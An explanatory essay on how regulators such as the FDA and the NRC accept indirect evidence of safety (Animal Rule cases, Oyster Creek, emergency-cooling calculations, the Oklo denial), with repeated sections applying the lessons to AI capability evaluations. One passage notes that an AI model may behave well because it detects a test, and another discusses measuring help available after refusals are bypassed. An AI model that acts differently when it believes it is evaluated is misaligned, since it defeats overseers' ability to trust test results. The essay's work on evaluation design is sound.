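To support the choice of human dose, researchers gave healthy volunteers 40 mg of the drug per kilogram and found blood levels similar to or higher than those in rabbits and monkeys on the same dose. The safety data came from 326 volunteers, four of whom had to stop the infusion early because of reactions such as hives. A group of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100, but only a 28% chance for a side effect that affects one in 1,000.

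The evidence for raxibacumab left several questions open. The company had not tested the drug in children and worked out their doses by simulation. Among the infected animals that died, those given raxibacumab alone had worse brain damage than those given placebo, although the survivors had none. *A Review of the Efficacy of FDA-Approved B. anthracis Anti-Toxin Agents* (Couse, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that none of the experiments on infected animals included the fluids and blood-pressure drugs that a patient in intensive care would receive. The review pooled 23 experiments on raxibacumab and two similar products and found that adding an antitoxin to antibiotics cut the risk of death by about a third, though only one of the 23 was statistically significant by itself.

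Human cases have provided little evidence of whether raxibacumab works. The manufacturer has a plan to study it in the next anthrax emergency. *Welder's Anthrax*, a review of infections with related bacteria that carry the anthrax toxin genes, lists seven metalworkers, five of whom died. One of the two survivors had received raxibacumab, but nobody can tell whether the drug saved that patient's life.

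### Tecovirimat, a drug that people later tested

The FDA approved the antiviral tecovirimat for smallpox under the Animal Rule. In 2022, a global outbreak of mpox, a related and usually milder disease, let researchers test the drug on patients. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* lists four randomised, placebo-controlled trials, including one with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The drug did not make patients' skin lesions heal faster in any of the four trials.

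Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, looked for an explanation. They infected 32 monkeys with mpox, started treating three groups after two, five or nine days, and left a fourth group untreated. Only two of the eight monkeys treated from day two developed lesions that progressed. Treatment from day five also helped, but treatment from day nine did very little. Patients in the human trials had started the drug an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began, whereas the animal studies behind the approval had mostly tested early treatment. The monkeys' lesions also healed in about the same time with or without the drug, so healing time may have been a poor measure of the drug's effect.

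The explanation is plausible, though the drug's manufacturer paid for this study and its employees helped design it. The trials don't show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, only how much a prediction from animals depends on details like the timing of treatment. None of the rule's four conditions covers timing, even though people in a real outbreak tend to see a doctor after they fall ill.

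### Surrogate endpoints and plausible mechanisms

The FDA also accepts indirect evidence from patients. In 1992, when people with AIDS could not wait years for survival data, it created accelerated approval. This lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a count of certain white blood cells, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company generally has to confirm the benefit afterwards.

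How well animal studies can stand in for human trials depends on what else is known. In 2000 the FDA approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax spores, using blood levels of the drug as the surrogate endpoint. Human volunteers who took the drug reached levels associated with better survival in infected animals, and doctors already knew that it cured other bacterial infections in people.

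In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer. The drug blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours, and in one trial it lengthened the typical time before the cancer worsened from about six months to about eleven. Later trials found a much smaller delay, and none showed that patients lived longer. The side effects included severe bleeding. The FDA's commissioner withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011. The mechanism was plausible, but nobody had established that delaying tumour growth with this drug would prolong these patients' lives.

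The FDA's February 2026 draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework covers treatments for so few people that a randomised trial is impossible, such as a gene editor made for one child's mutation. The framework calls for more than a good theory. The developer should identify the specific defect that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it, and confirm that the treatment reached its target. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses without treatment, which in effect serve as a historical control, so that reviewers can see whether patients did better than expected.

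### When a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one

The FDA accepts a stand-in when independent knowledge connects it to the real outcome. For pyridostigmine, this was knowledge of the enzyme, and for ciprofloxacin, it was the drug's record against other infections. More data on the stand-in alone would not have established the connection. For example, another thousand scans of shrinking tumours would not have shown whether Avastin prolonged lives.

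Uplift trials raise the same problem when volunteers grow a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Evaluators could use the Animal Rule to work out what they would need to know before relying on the result.

Evaluators would first need to know what makes the dangerous task difficult. If amateurs usually fail because they cannot keep their cell cultures alive, the harmless task should include that step, and the model should be able to help with it as it would in the dangerous task. People who have worked with both the harmless and the dangerous virus would have to compare the two procedures. Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model may help freely with a harmless virus and refuse to discuss a dangerous one. The harmless task then measures how much help an attacker could get after bypassing the refusals, and a safeguard evaluation has to measure how hard they are to bypass.

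Testing the model on several different harmless tasks would help. If the model helped with one task and not another, the developer would need an independent explanation for the difference, like the enzyme in the soman case, before choosing which result to believe. The measure of success should be a working result in the laboratory, since a better score on a written test may not lead to one.

Raxibacumab's developer had to show that people would get at least as much of the drug as the animals did. In a test of whether an AI model could help an attacker, the equivalent of the dose is the amount of help. Because the test is for harm, the requirement is reversed, and volunteers should get at least as much time, equipment and access to the model as a real attacker would have. An afternoon of testing in the laboratory provides little evidence about what someone could do if they kept trying for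 six months.

A developer would usually want to argue that the model is safe to release because the volunteers could not do the harmless task. That inference works only if the harmless task is no harder than the dangerous one. Even then, if all 50 volunteers failed, the true success rate among similar people could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

Regulators could settle some of this in advance. The FDA qualifies an animal model for a stated use so that it need not review the model afresh for every company, although it still checks whether the model suits each drug. An agency could qualify a harmless task in the same way, but would have to check it again as AI models gained new abilities.

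The hardest evidence to obtain would be cases in which someone had observed both the stand-in and the real outcome. Investigators can find such cases for hacking by comparing a model's performance on a simulated network with what attackers using it achieve on real ones. There are none for an engineered epidemic, so the argument would rest entirely on understanding the stand-in task and the real one, and Leber's objection would apply in full. A developer could at least copy the Animal Rule's field-study requirement by deciding before release which records to keep and who would examine them if someone tried to misuse the model.

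## Reasonable assurance in a contested hearing: the Oyster Creek reactor

In July 2005, AmerGen applied to run its Oyster Creek reactor for twenty years beyond April 2009, when the licence would expire. Six citizens' and environmental groups objected because a steel shell around the reactor had corroded. They later asked the NRC to decide how much confidence "reasonable assurance" requires.

Under the renewal rules, AmerGen had to show that it would manage the effects of ageing well enough for the plant to keep meeting its "current licensing basis", meaning the requirements, commitments and design documents that already applied to it. The groups opposing renewal could argue that the plant would fall short of those requirements, but not that the requirements were too weak.

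### The corroded steel

The shell was about 100 feet tall and shaped like an upside-down light bulb. If a pipe inside it broke, the shell would contain the radioactive material. A bed of sand originally supported the lower part of the shell from the outside. According to the NRC's *Initial Decision* (2007), the plant's previous owner discovered in the late 1980s that water had leaked into the sand during refuelling, when workers flood a cavity above the reactor. The wet sand had rusted the steel there, which was designed to be 1.154 inches thick, and the worst area had lost about 0.35 inch. The owner removed the sand, coated the steel with three layers of epoxy, and took steps to stop the cavity leaking.

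General Electric calculated whether the shell would be strong enough without the sand. The main danger was buckling, and the worst case was an earthquake while the reactor was shut down and the cavity above it was full of water. The engineering code for pressure vessels required a safety factor of 2.0, so the shell had to withstand twice the stress it would face in that case. General Electric found that it would if the steel was 0.736 inch thick throughout the corroded region, and this became the required average thickness. Small areas could be thinner, down to 0.490 inch for a spot no more than 2.5 inches across.

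AmerGen measured the steel with ultrasound from inside the shell, at 19 fixed locations. Engineers had chosen these locations after taking more than 1,000 readings to find the thinnest metal in each section. The lowest average thickness at any location since 1992 was 0.800 inch. The required thickness was 0.736 inch, which left a margin of 0.064 inch, or about 1.6 millimetres.

### Whether the margin would last

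A licensing board of three administrative judges heard the case in September 2007. The groups' objections had already led AmerGen to promise ultrasound measurements of this region during the renewal period, which its application had not included. The remaining question was whether measuring every four years was often enough.

The board thought further corrosion was unlikely, but it also calculated how much metal the shell would lose if it was wrong. It took the fastest corrosion rate ever measured in the region, 0.039 inch a year, which had occurred when wet sand lay against bare steel, and assumed that the outside of the shell would be wet for 30 days at each refuelling, once every two years. That gave a loss of about 0.006 inch in four years. The board added 0.008 inch for possible corrosion on the inside, for a total of 0.014 inch, less than a quarter of the margin.

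The result depends heavily on the 30-day assumption. If the outside stayed wet all year, corrosion at the same rate would use up the margin in about 20 months, long before the next measurement. The board assumed 30 days because it had found that the refuelling cavity was the only source of water. Earlier investigations had ruled out other sources, and the groups' only expert witness, the corrosion consultant Rudolf Hausler, told the judges he had no evidence of another source.

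Even on the board's assumptions, the shell might not have stayed thick enough for the whole renewal period. A loss of 0.014 inch every four years adds up to 0.070 inch over twenty years, slightly more than the margin. AmerGen could still give reasonable assurance because it would measure the steel every four years and would have to act if it found significant corrosion.

### The argument for 95% confidence

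The groups wanted AmerGen to show with 95% confidence that the steel met the thickness requirements. Suppose engineers estimate an average thickness of 0.800 inch, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in such an estimate) of 0.05 inch. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 90% chance that the true average exceeds the required 0.736 inch. This evidence would meet a preponderance test but not a 95% test. With a standard error of 0.02 inch, the evidence would meet both.

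The groups told the commissioners that AmerGen and the NRC staff had accepted the 95% figure. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), the commissioners replied that witnesses for both had instead testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice called for it. The commissioners tied reasonable assurance to technical judgment and to compliance proved by a preponderance of the evidence, rather than to any percentage.

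The NRC needs reasonable assurance that a plant will provide adequate protection, and at Oyster Creek that assurance depended on several narrower claims.

| Standard | What it meant for the shell |
|---|---|
| Adequate protection | The public is safe enough from a release of radioactive material |
| Reasonable assurance | The NRC can be confident that the shell will keep doing its job during the renewal period |
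| Compliance with the requirements | The shell keeps a safety factor of 2.0, which General Electric's analysis linked to an average thickness of 0.736 inch |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The shell will more likely than not stay above the required thickness between measurements |

The safety factor built a margin into the requirements, so AmerGen did not win by showing that the plant was 51% likely to be safe. An NRC engineer illustrated this margin by accepting, for the sake of argument, Hausler's maps, which showed thinner steel than AmerGen's figures did. The safety factor came out at 1.9, which would have violated the requirement, but the shell could still have withstood nearly twice the stress of the postulated accident.

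The previous owner had earlier used a 95% confidence interval to calculate the figure that became the minimum thickness. It fitted a trend to its measurements and took the lower end of the interval as a cautious forecast of how thin the steel would be when repairs began. It gave that figure, 0.736 inch, to General Electric, whose analysis showed that a shell of that thickness would meet the code.

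### What the hearing left out

The margin of 0.064 inch was only as reliable as General Electric's model, and the judges never heard a challenge to the model's assumptions. In January 2007, Sandia National Laboratories published an NRC-commissioned study of the shell. Sandia had used a capacity reduction factor of 0.207, while General Electric had used 0.340. This factor lowers a shell's theoretical strength to allow for imperfections in real shells, so General Electric's higher value assumed a stronger shell.

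Within weeks, the groups asked to add this issue to the case. They argued that the required average thickness should be about 0.844 inch. In the 2006 measurements, four of the 19 locations averaged less than that. Engineers had deliberately measured where the steel was thinnest, so these results would not have proved that the shell was too weak. But if the board had subtracted 0.844 from 0.800 inch, it would have found a shortfall of 0.044 inch instead of a margin.

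The board rejected the challenge as late. General Electric's study dated from 1991, and the NRC staff had discussed the higher factor in a 1992 report that the groups had attached to their petition. The commissioners agreed and added that even a timely challenge would have failed, because the thickness requirements were part of the current licensing basis. The board also excluded objections to where AmerGen took its measurements and how it analysed them statistically, mostly because they were late.

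Sandia's result favoured AmerGen. Using the lower factor and its best estimates of the actual thickness, Sandia calculated a safety factor of 2.15. Experts at Brookhaven National Laboratory had also reviewed General Electric's analysis in the early 1990s. So the model had received outside scrutiny, and the groups' objection may well have failed on its merits. But the NRC had chosen the reviewers, and the groups had no chance to question the model at the hearing.

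### Judge Baratta's reservation

Anthony Baratta, one of the three judges, agreed that AmerGen should win but thought the evidence had a gap, because nobody had calculated the safety factor of the shell in its actual condition. General Electric had modelled a uniformly thin shell, and Sandia had relied on a small set of measurements that left large areas uncovered. Baratta thought the true safety factor was probably above 2.0, but he still wanted a cautious analysis of the real shell before the renewal period began, including an estimate of the thickness between the measured points.

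AmerGen had already promised a detailed three-dimensional analysis, and the NRC made it a condition of the licence. The commissioners held that this analysis would achieve what Baratta wanted. They told their staff to examine it closely, but did not require the full review to be finished before the licence was issued. The NRC's *Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station*, a timeline of the application, dates the new licence to 8 April 2009, one day before the old one expired.

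Later that year, the NRC (2009) described the results in a letter to a member of Congress. The new model divided the shell into about 400,000 elements and put the thin patches where inspectors had found them. The shell met the code even when the engineers reduced the thicknesses to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. A contractor for the state of New Jersey and the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety reached the same conclusion. The congressman had asked the NRC to have Sandia review the new analysis, but the NRC declined because three separate analyses already agreed.

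The extra analysis supported the board's decision, but it arrived too late for the hearing. If it had shown a safety factor below 2.0, AmerGen would have had to tell the NRC and correct the problem, and the groups would have had to persuade the agency to act against a plant that already had its licence.

### The line of authority

The commissioners and the board relied on earlier decisions. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976), opponents of a Virginia plant built near a geological fault argued for a standard close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a federal appeals court refused to require it. In the *Zion* decision of 1980, an NRC appeal board held that an applicant was "not obliged to meet an absolute standard" and could show reasonable assurance by a preponderance of the evidence.

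In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the Union wanted the NRC to define "adequate protection" by objective criteria, so that the public could tell when the agency had to order improvements at existing plants. The court allowed the NRC to decide case by case, using its technical expertise, instead of following "a mechanical verbal formula". A year later, in a separate case with the same name, the court upheld the NRC's late-objection rules, which later kept General Electric's model out of the Oyster Creek hearing.

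These decisions make it hard to argue successfully that reasonable assurance means a fixed percentage. They give much less guidance on how weak the evidence can be before the NRC's judgment becomes unreasonable. The groups took their case to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which upheld the renewal in 2011. Courts defer to the NRC on technical questions, so the ruling added little to the evidence about the steel.

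### Is the standard only compliance?

The groups accused the board of treating compliance with a few thickness limits as equivalent to reasonable assurance. There is some truth in this. The board called compliance with the regulations a "touchstone" for reasonable assurance, citing *Maine Yankee* (1973), an Atomic Energy Commission decision. Opponents of a renewal application also cannot challenge the requirements themselves. If General Electric had set the thickness limit too low, AmerGen could have proved compliance with a limit that did not protect the public.

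Besides comparing measurements with a limit, the board considered where water could come from, whether the epoxy might fail, whether inspectors would notice, and how much steel the shell could lose before the next measurement. The judges could not answer those questions for Oyster Creek from any regulation, so they had to assess the evidence. They gave less weight to Hausler's views on the coating because his experience came from oil fields, where conditions are much harsher.

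The NRC's defenders can also point out that a percentage would have covered only part of the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the thickness of the steel accounts for measurement errors, but not for the chance that a worker forgets to open a valve.

Something like that happened during refuelling in late 2008, after the hearing had closed. NRC inspectors reported that part of the coating that sealed the cavity had come loose and that water had reached four sections of the shell's outer wall. At one point a drain valve was closed when it should have been open. Two of the five tubes that should have carried water to collection bottles were lying on the floor. Inspectors also found a rust stain and a blister in the epoxy coating. The stain was visible on a 2006 video, although AmerGen's experts had told the board that the epoxy coating was in "pristine condition" that year.

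Gregory Jaczko, one of the four commissioners, dissented in part. He argued that the board had relied on promises that the company had failed to keep, and that workers had found the water only by chance. He would have granted the licence but moved the next full inspection from 2012 to 2010. The other commissioners refused to change the date. The rust under the blister had removed only about 0.003 inch of steel, and the company would do further checks in 2010 anyway.

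The majority had good evidence that the shell was still thick enough. Jaczko was concerned about whether the company could carry out its safety plan, and measuring the steel could not settle that. The experts had been wrong about how well the plan would work, but the damage was small because the shell had several layers of protection and some thickness to spare.

The groups asked the NRC to reopen the case because of the inspection report. Until the hearing closed, AmerGen had to prove that its plan was good enough, but now the groups had to show that the new evidence raised a significant safety issue and would probably have changed the result. The commissioners held that the groups had shown neither.

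Reasonable assurance at Oyster Creek therefore meant more than compliance, but it still depended on the quality of the existing requirements. Where a detailed requirement applied, the board accepted it without asking whether it was strict enough, and it relied on expert judgment to settle questions the requirements left open.

### Reasonable assurance without detailed rules

Early versions of California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, used the phrase "reasonable assurance." An AI developer required to provide such assurance would lack most of what AmerGen could rely on. Engineers knew how a steel shell fails and could measure its thickness. An established code set the safety factor, and a model linked the steel's thickness to the load that would buckle it. AI evaluations have no comparable code, and for the most serious harms nobody has established what test result would indicate that a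 model is dangerous.

Without such a code, the developer might set its own limit, such as not releasing any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in a hacking evaluation. If its new model completed 12%, the developer could easily prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the model complied. But that would be reassuring only if someone had shown that a model scoring 20% was safe to release. General Electric's minimum thickness also started with a figure from the plant's owner, but engineers then tested that figure against a code the owner had not written.

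A regulator could link the margin to the time between tests, as the board did with inspections. If better prompts and tools raised the model's score by half a percentage point a month, the margin of eight points would last 16 months, and a yearly test would catch the change before the margin ran out. Periodic inspection works for corrosion because steel usually thins gradually. An AI model's abilities can improve suddenly when someone connects it to a new tool, so the developer would also need to repeat the test after any such change.

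The regulator could instead judge each model individually, as the court allowed the NRC to do in the *Union of Concerned Scientists* case. The court relied on the agency's technical expertise, and a new AI regulator would have to acquire such expertise before it could make the same argument. The new regulator would also have no current licensing basis to protect from challenge, so opponents could question the developer's limits and the design of its tests. The groups at Oyster Creek could not question General Electric's model in this way. Hearings would take longer, but opponents could scrutinize the assumptions behind the safety claim.

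## How a reactor model earns trust: emergency cooling and the Oklo refusal

The NRC relied on General Electric's calculation, rather than a physical shaking test, to judge whether the Oyster Creek reactor's steel shell would buckle. Reactor licences depend on many such calculations because the worst accidents are too dangerous to stage at a working plant and too rare to wait for. Engineers have worked for more than fifty years on one of these accidents, the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a large pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes.

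When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after shutdown. If the core lost its cooling water, the cladding (the metal tubes that hold the fuel) would overheat and react with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. Emergency core cooling systems pump water back in. Before licensing a plant, the regulator needs to know how hot the cladding would get before that water reached it.

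### The hearings and the pessimistic rule

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Steam rushing towards the break swept out most of the emergency water before it could reach the core.

The test raised the possibility that the industry's computer codes, which calculate how water, steam and heat move, left out something important. It didn't prove that a full-size plant would fail, because water boils more readily in a scale model. Shrinking every length by a factor of ten cuts the volume by a factor of 1,000 but the wall area by only 100, so each litre of water touches ten times as much hot metal.

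The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim limits in 1971 and opened a public hearing on them in January 1972. The hearing ran into 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the manufacturers' engineers at length, and several specialists from the government's own laboratories testified that they doubted the codes. The manufacturers answered that their assumptions were pessimistic enough to cover the gaps.

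The commission's final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, took effect in 1974. It limits the cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C), down from 2,300°F in the interim version, and also limits how much of the metal may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. An attachment, Appendix K, specifies the assumptions companies are to use in calculating these figures.

| Part of the calculation | What Appendix K required in 1974 |
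|---|---|
| Power before the accident | 2% above the licensed level |
| Heat from the fuel after shutdown | 20% above the published standard of 1971 |
| Emergency water injected while steam is rushing out of a broken inlet pipe | All of it is lost |
| Fuel that dries out in this early phase | Water cannot wet it again until the phase ends |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

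The commission could not make the codes accurate, so it made them err in a known direction. The third row lists the worrying Idaho result as an assumption. A plant that stays below 2,200°F under these assumptions probably has a large safety margin.

Pessimism of this kind works only for problems that someone has thought of. A large broken pipe had dominated the hearings, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a much smaller leak, from a valve that stuck open. The emergency pumps started, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. Safety margins in the calculations for a large pipe break could not have prevented this.

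### An accident on purpose

The government also built a reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), to stage accidents under test conditions. It produced up to 50 megawatts of heat and had about a sixtieth of the volume of a commercial plant. Before a test, engineers ran their computer codes and wrote down the predictions. They then opened valves to imitate a broken pipe and compared the results with the predictions.

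In the first large-break test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the cladding peaked at about 960°F. Water rewetted the hot fuel within seconds, which Appendix K did not allow companies to assume. The reactor was running at about half power, which made the test easy, but the cladding still reached only about 1,500°F in a 1982 test at higher power.

These results were reassuring, but the thermometers fixed to the outside of the fuel rods may have helped to cool the rods. LOFT was also small, with fuel less than half as tall as a commercial reactor's. Later experiments in Germany used a full-size reactor vessel, with injected steam in place of nuclear fuel, and showed that more of the emergency water got through than small-scale tests had suggested. Engineers could then check whether one code predicted the results at several sizes.

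### Realistic calculation and the 59 runs

By 1988 the NRC had enough experimental evidence to let companies either keep using Appendix K or calculate what would realistically happen and state how uncertain the answer was. The amended rule, in eCFR, requires anyone who chooses the realistic method to compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, describes a way to do this. Experts rank the physical processes that matter most in the accident, check how well the model predicts each one in experiments of different sizes, and combine the remaining errors into a range for the final temperature. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, treats the method as good practice.

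The rule gives no number for "high", but the NRC accepts 95% in its guidance. Companies commonly meet the 95/95 criterion using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

Suppose a company doesn't know exactly how large the break would be, how much heat the fuel would give off or how quickly that heat would reach the cladding. For each run of the code, a computer picks a random value for each from the range that experiments support, then calculates the peak temperature. The company does this 59 times, and the highest result is 1,950°F.

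Let T be the unknown temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. As with the 59 valves, the chance that all 59 runs stay below T is 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. The chance that the hottest run reaches T or higher is therefore just over 95%. The company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are no hotter than 1,950°F. With 58 runs, the confidence would be just under 95%.

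The method works for any distribution of temperatures and any number of uncertain inputs. A company that doesn't want to rely on its most extreme run can do 93 runs and use the second-highest result.

But it must choose the number of runs in advance. If it disliked the highest of its 59 results, ran a fresh set of 59 and reported the lower of the two maximums, its confidence would fall to about 90%. Drug companies have to write a protocol before a trial for much the same reason.

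### What 95/95 leaves out

The 59 runs are a random sample of what the code can produce, which may differ from what a reactor can do. If the code wrongly lets all the emergency water reach the core, every run will give temperatures that are too low, however many runs the company does. The company's input ranges also have to be right, and only experiments can show whether they are. The rule therefore requires comparisons with data as well as a statement of uncertainty.

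The percentage also applies only if the pipe breaks. If that happened once in 100,000 years of operation, and 5% of breaks led to temperatures above the limit, the plant would exceed the limit about once in two million years. These figures are invented, but they show why 95/95 doesn't mean the NRC accepts a 5% chance of disaster.

The Oyster Creek commissioners refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence. The cooling rule is consistent with that refusal, because its percentage is used only to decide whether one calculation meets one requirement. When the NRC wants the number to be binding, it writes the number into the rule. For example, its 2026 rules for new reactors include a 95/95 test to show that stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction.

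### Designs without a track record

The 1974 rule covers reactors that use ordinary water and a particular kind of fuel. For other designs, the NRC has a more general requirement, 10 CFR 50.43(e), which applicants can meet in two ways.

Under paragraph (e)(1), a company must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature by analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of them, and show that the features work acceptably together. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also requires "sufficient data" to assess the company's analytical tools over a sufficient range of normal operation, changing conditions and specified accidents.

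Under paragraph (e)(2), the applicant can test a prototype over the same range of conditions. The NRC defines a prototype plant in the eCFR as similar to the planned design "in all features and size", apart from any extra safety features. Testing at full size avoids the problem of scale that complicated the early Idaho tests and LOFT. Because a prototype could still have an accident, the NRC may add conditions on its location and operation, according to FindLaw's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*.

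### Why the NRC refused Oklo

In March 2020, the Californian company Oklo applied to build and run a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, Aurora would have used sealed heat pipes to carry heat away from the core and produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. A typical large reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts.

NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the agency's account of what followed. Staff found gaps in the application at once. They could have declined to accept it, but they invented a two-step review that allowed about five months to fill the gaps before the full review began. They wanted more information on four subjects, and two were still unresolved when the review ended.

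One was the maximum credible accident, the worst accident that could realistically happen. Oklo had its own method for choosing this accident but did not explain in enough detail how it reached its result. The choice matters because a company that picks too mild an accident can prove that its reactor would survive it and still not show that the reactor would survive a worse one that could realistically happen.

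The other was which equipment to classify as safety-related, a label that brings strict quality requirements. Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no such equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. This could be true of a very small reactor, which contains much less radioactive material than a large one. But the claim was unusual and concerned the three most basic safety functions, and the staff wanted to see the technical reasons.

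Meetings, audits and written questions followed. In December 2020 Oklo asked for a pause, and in July 2021 it submitted two general reports on its methods. The staff found the reports too conceptual for another engineer to follow the methods and repeat the results. They listed eight areas where they needed more information and held three public meetings to explain the list. The staff judged that Oklo's revised reports contained "no new substantive information", and on 6 January 2022 the NRC denied the application.

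The NRC made no finding that Aurora was unsafe. It said the denial was not a decision on the merits, and Oklo was free to apply again. The burden of proof decided the case, because Oklo needed permission and had not supplied the evidence. The NRC did not have to identify an accident that would harm anyone.

Oklo told POWER Magazine that it was still "eager to continue moving forward" with the NRC (*NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor*). The company also had some relevant experimental evidence. In 1986, operators at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho with metal fuel similar to Aurora's, switched off the main cooling pumps at full power with the automatic shutdown disabled, and the reactor powered down without damage. But EBR-II sat in a pool of liquid sodium and had no heat pipes, so the experiment could support only part of the case for Aurora.

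### What has happened since

Oklo has since made Aurora much larger and taken it to another regulator, the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors for research and demonstration. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects for a pilot programme meant to get new designs running quickly. In June 2026 it approved Aurora's preliminary safety analysis, including an analysis of possible accidents. Oklo still wants an NRC licence for commercial operation, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026).

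Oklo is already running a different reactor, Groves, a test reactor in Texas for making isotopes. *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that Groves achieved a chain reaction in August 2026, the fifth reactor in the pilot programme to do so. The department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November. Oklo plans to use Groves to check its engineering models, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). That should be useful, but Groves is not a prototype of Aurora, and running it normally will not show how Aurora would behave in an accident.

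In October 2026 the NRC added paragraph (f) to section 50.43, which lets companies cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the military as evidence that a design works. They must show how that authorisation meets the NRC's own requirements and account for any changes in the design, the site or the safety assumptions. The NRC adopted the rule in response to a 2025 executive order, under which its reviewers should look only at new risks, not those the other agency has already addressed. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how thorough the first review was. A company could now come to the NRC with a working reactor and real measurements, which Oklo did not have in 2020, but also with assumptions that nobody will check again.

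### What Part 53 changes

The NRC wrote most of its older rules for large water-cooled reactors, and Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that many new designs do not fit them. Part 53, which took effect in April 2026, is an alternative for any type of reactor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Part 53 is less prescriptive and that companies can still apply under the old rules.

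Risk analysis is central to Part 53. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list what could go wrong, follow each chain of events to its end and estimate how often it would happen. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, and a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100, the plant loses cooling in this way once in ten million years. That holds only if the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the plant loses cooling about once in a million years, mostly because of the shared supply.

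eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* lets a company use such an assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or both. The company uses the results to choose which accidents to study and which equipment to classify as important, and it must update the analysis at least every five years. Part 53 gives companies more freedom in how they make these two choices, but it would not have excused Oklo, which failed to explain both.

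The evidence requirements are close to the old ones. Companies must use analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these to demonstrate that safety features work. They must also qualify their computer codes "for the range of conditions for which they are to be used". They must still analyse the most serious design accidents conservatively, assuming that only safety-related equipment and approved human actions are available. A company that classified no equipment as safety-related would therefore have to show that its reactor stayed safe without relying on any equipment.

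The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further by letting plant owners change some calculation methods without prior NRC review if they ran an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty. This would speed up improvements but leave more of the checking to the companies whose plants depend on the results.

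### What AI evaluations lack

Reactor codes start from known laws. Mass, energy and momentum are conserved in a small test loop just as they are in a power station, so there is some reason to expect a code that fits one to work for the other. These laws rule out many wrong answers, although the formulas for mixtures of water and steam are largely fits to experiments. AI developers have also found regularities, which let them predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they train it with more computing power. But no known law connects that error to whether the model will help someone build a weapon, or connects the model's behaviour in a test to its behaviour in actual use.

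AI evaluators have one advantage over reactor engineers, who cannot melt down a commercial reactor as a test. An AI developer can test the actual model it plans to release, thousands of times and fairly cheaply, without extrapolating from a small copy. But the test setting, such as a simulated office or computer network, is a simplified copy of the real one, and nobody has run the equivalent of the Idaho and German experiments to learn which simplifications matter. Such experiments would give a model the same task in increasingly realistic settings and compare the results with predictions made beforehand to find where the predictions failed.

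Measurement can also disturb the result, as the thermometers may have done at LOFT. Engineers could study that effect by heating similar rods with and without thermometers. The comparison is harder when an AI model behaves well because it detects a test, since evaluators have to observe the model without giving it any sign that they are.

A validated code also has a stated range. If engineers have checked it at several pressures, they can usually trust it at the pressures in between, and they know when a new plant falls outside that range. The range can still be too wide. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits for cladding after research showed that hydrogen absorbed over years of use makes the metal brittle sooner than the 1974 limits allowed for.

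An AI developer could state some of the conditions for its tests, such as how long the testers tried, which tools the model had and whether anyone had retrained it. Saying what happens between the tested cases would be much harder. Requests to a model don't lie on a scale as pressures do, and two that look almost identical to a person can get opposite answers. A developer that has tested 10,000 requests therefore has no established way to tell which untested ones its results cover.

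## Bank supervision: Silicon Valley Bank and the 2026 definition of an unsafe practice

Oklo needed the NRC's permission to build its reactor. A bank likewise needs a charter to open, but after that it may take deposits and make loans until somebody stops it. A supervisor who thinks the bank is taking reckless risks has to make the case.

Examiners are well placed to build one. They inspect a bank's books, question its managers and study the models it uses to measure its own risks. Most of what they find never reaches a hearing. They rate the bank's condition and write to it about problems. For more serious problems, they issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct. If the bank doesn't correct it, the supervisor can make an informal agreement with the bank or bring charges under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act.

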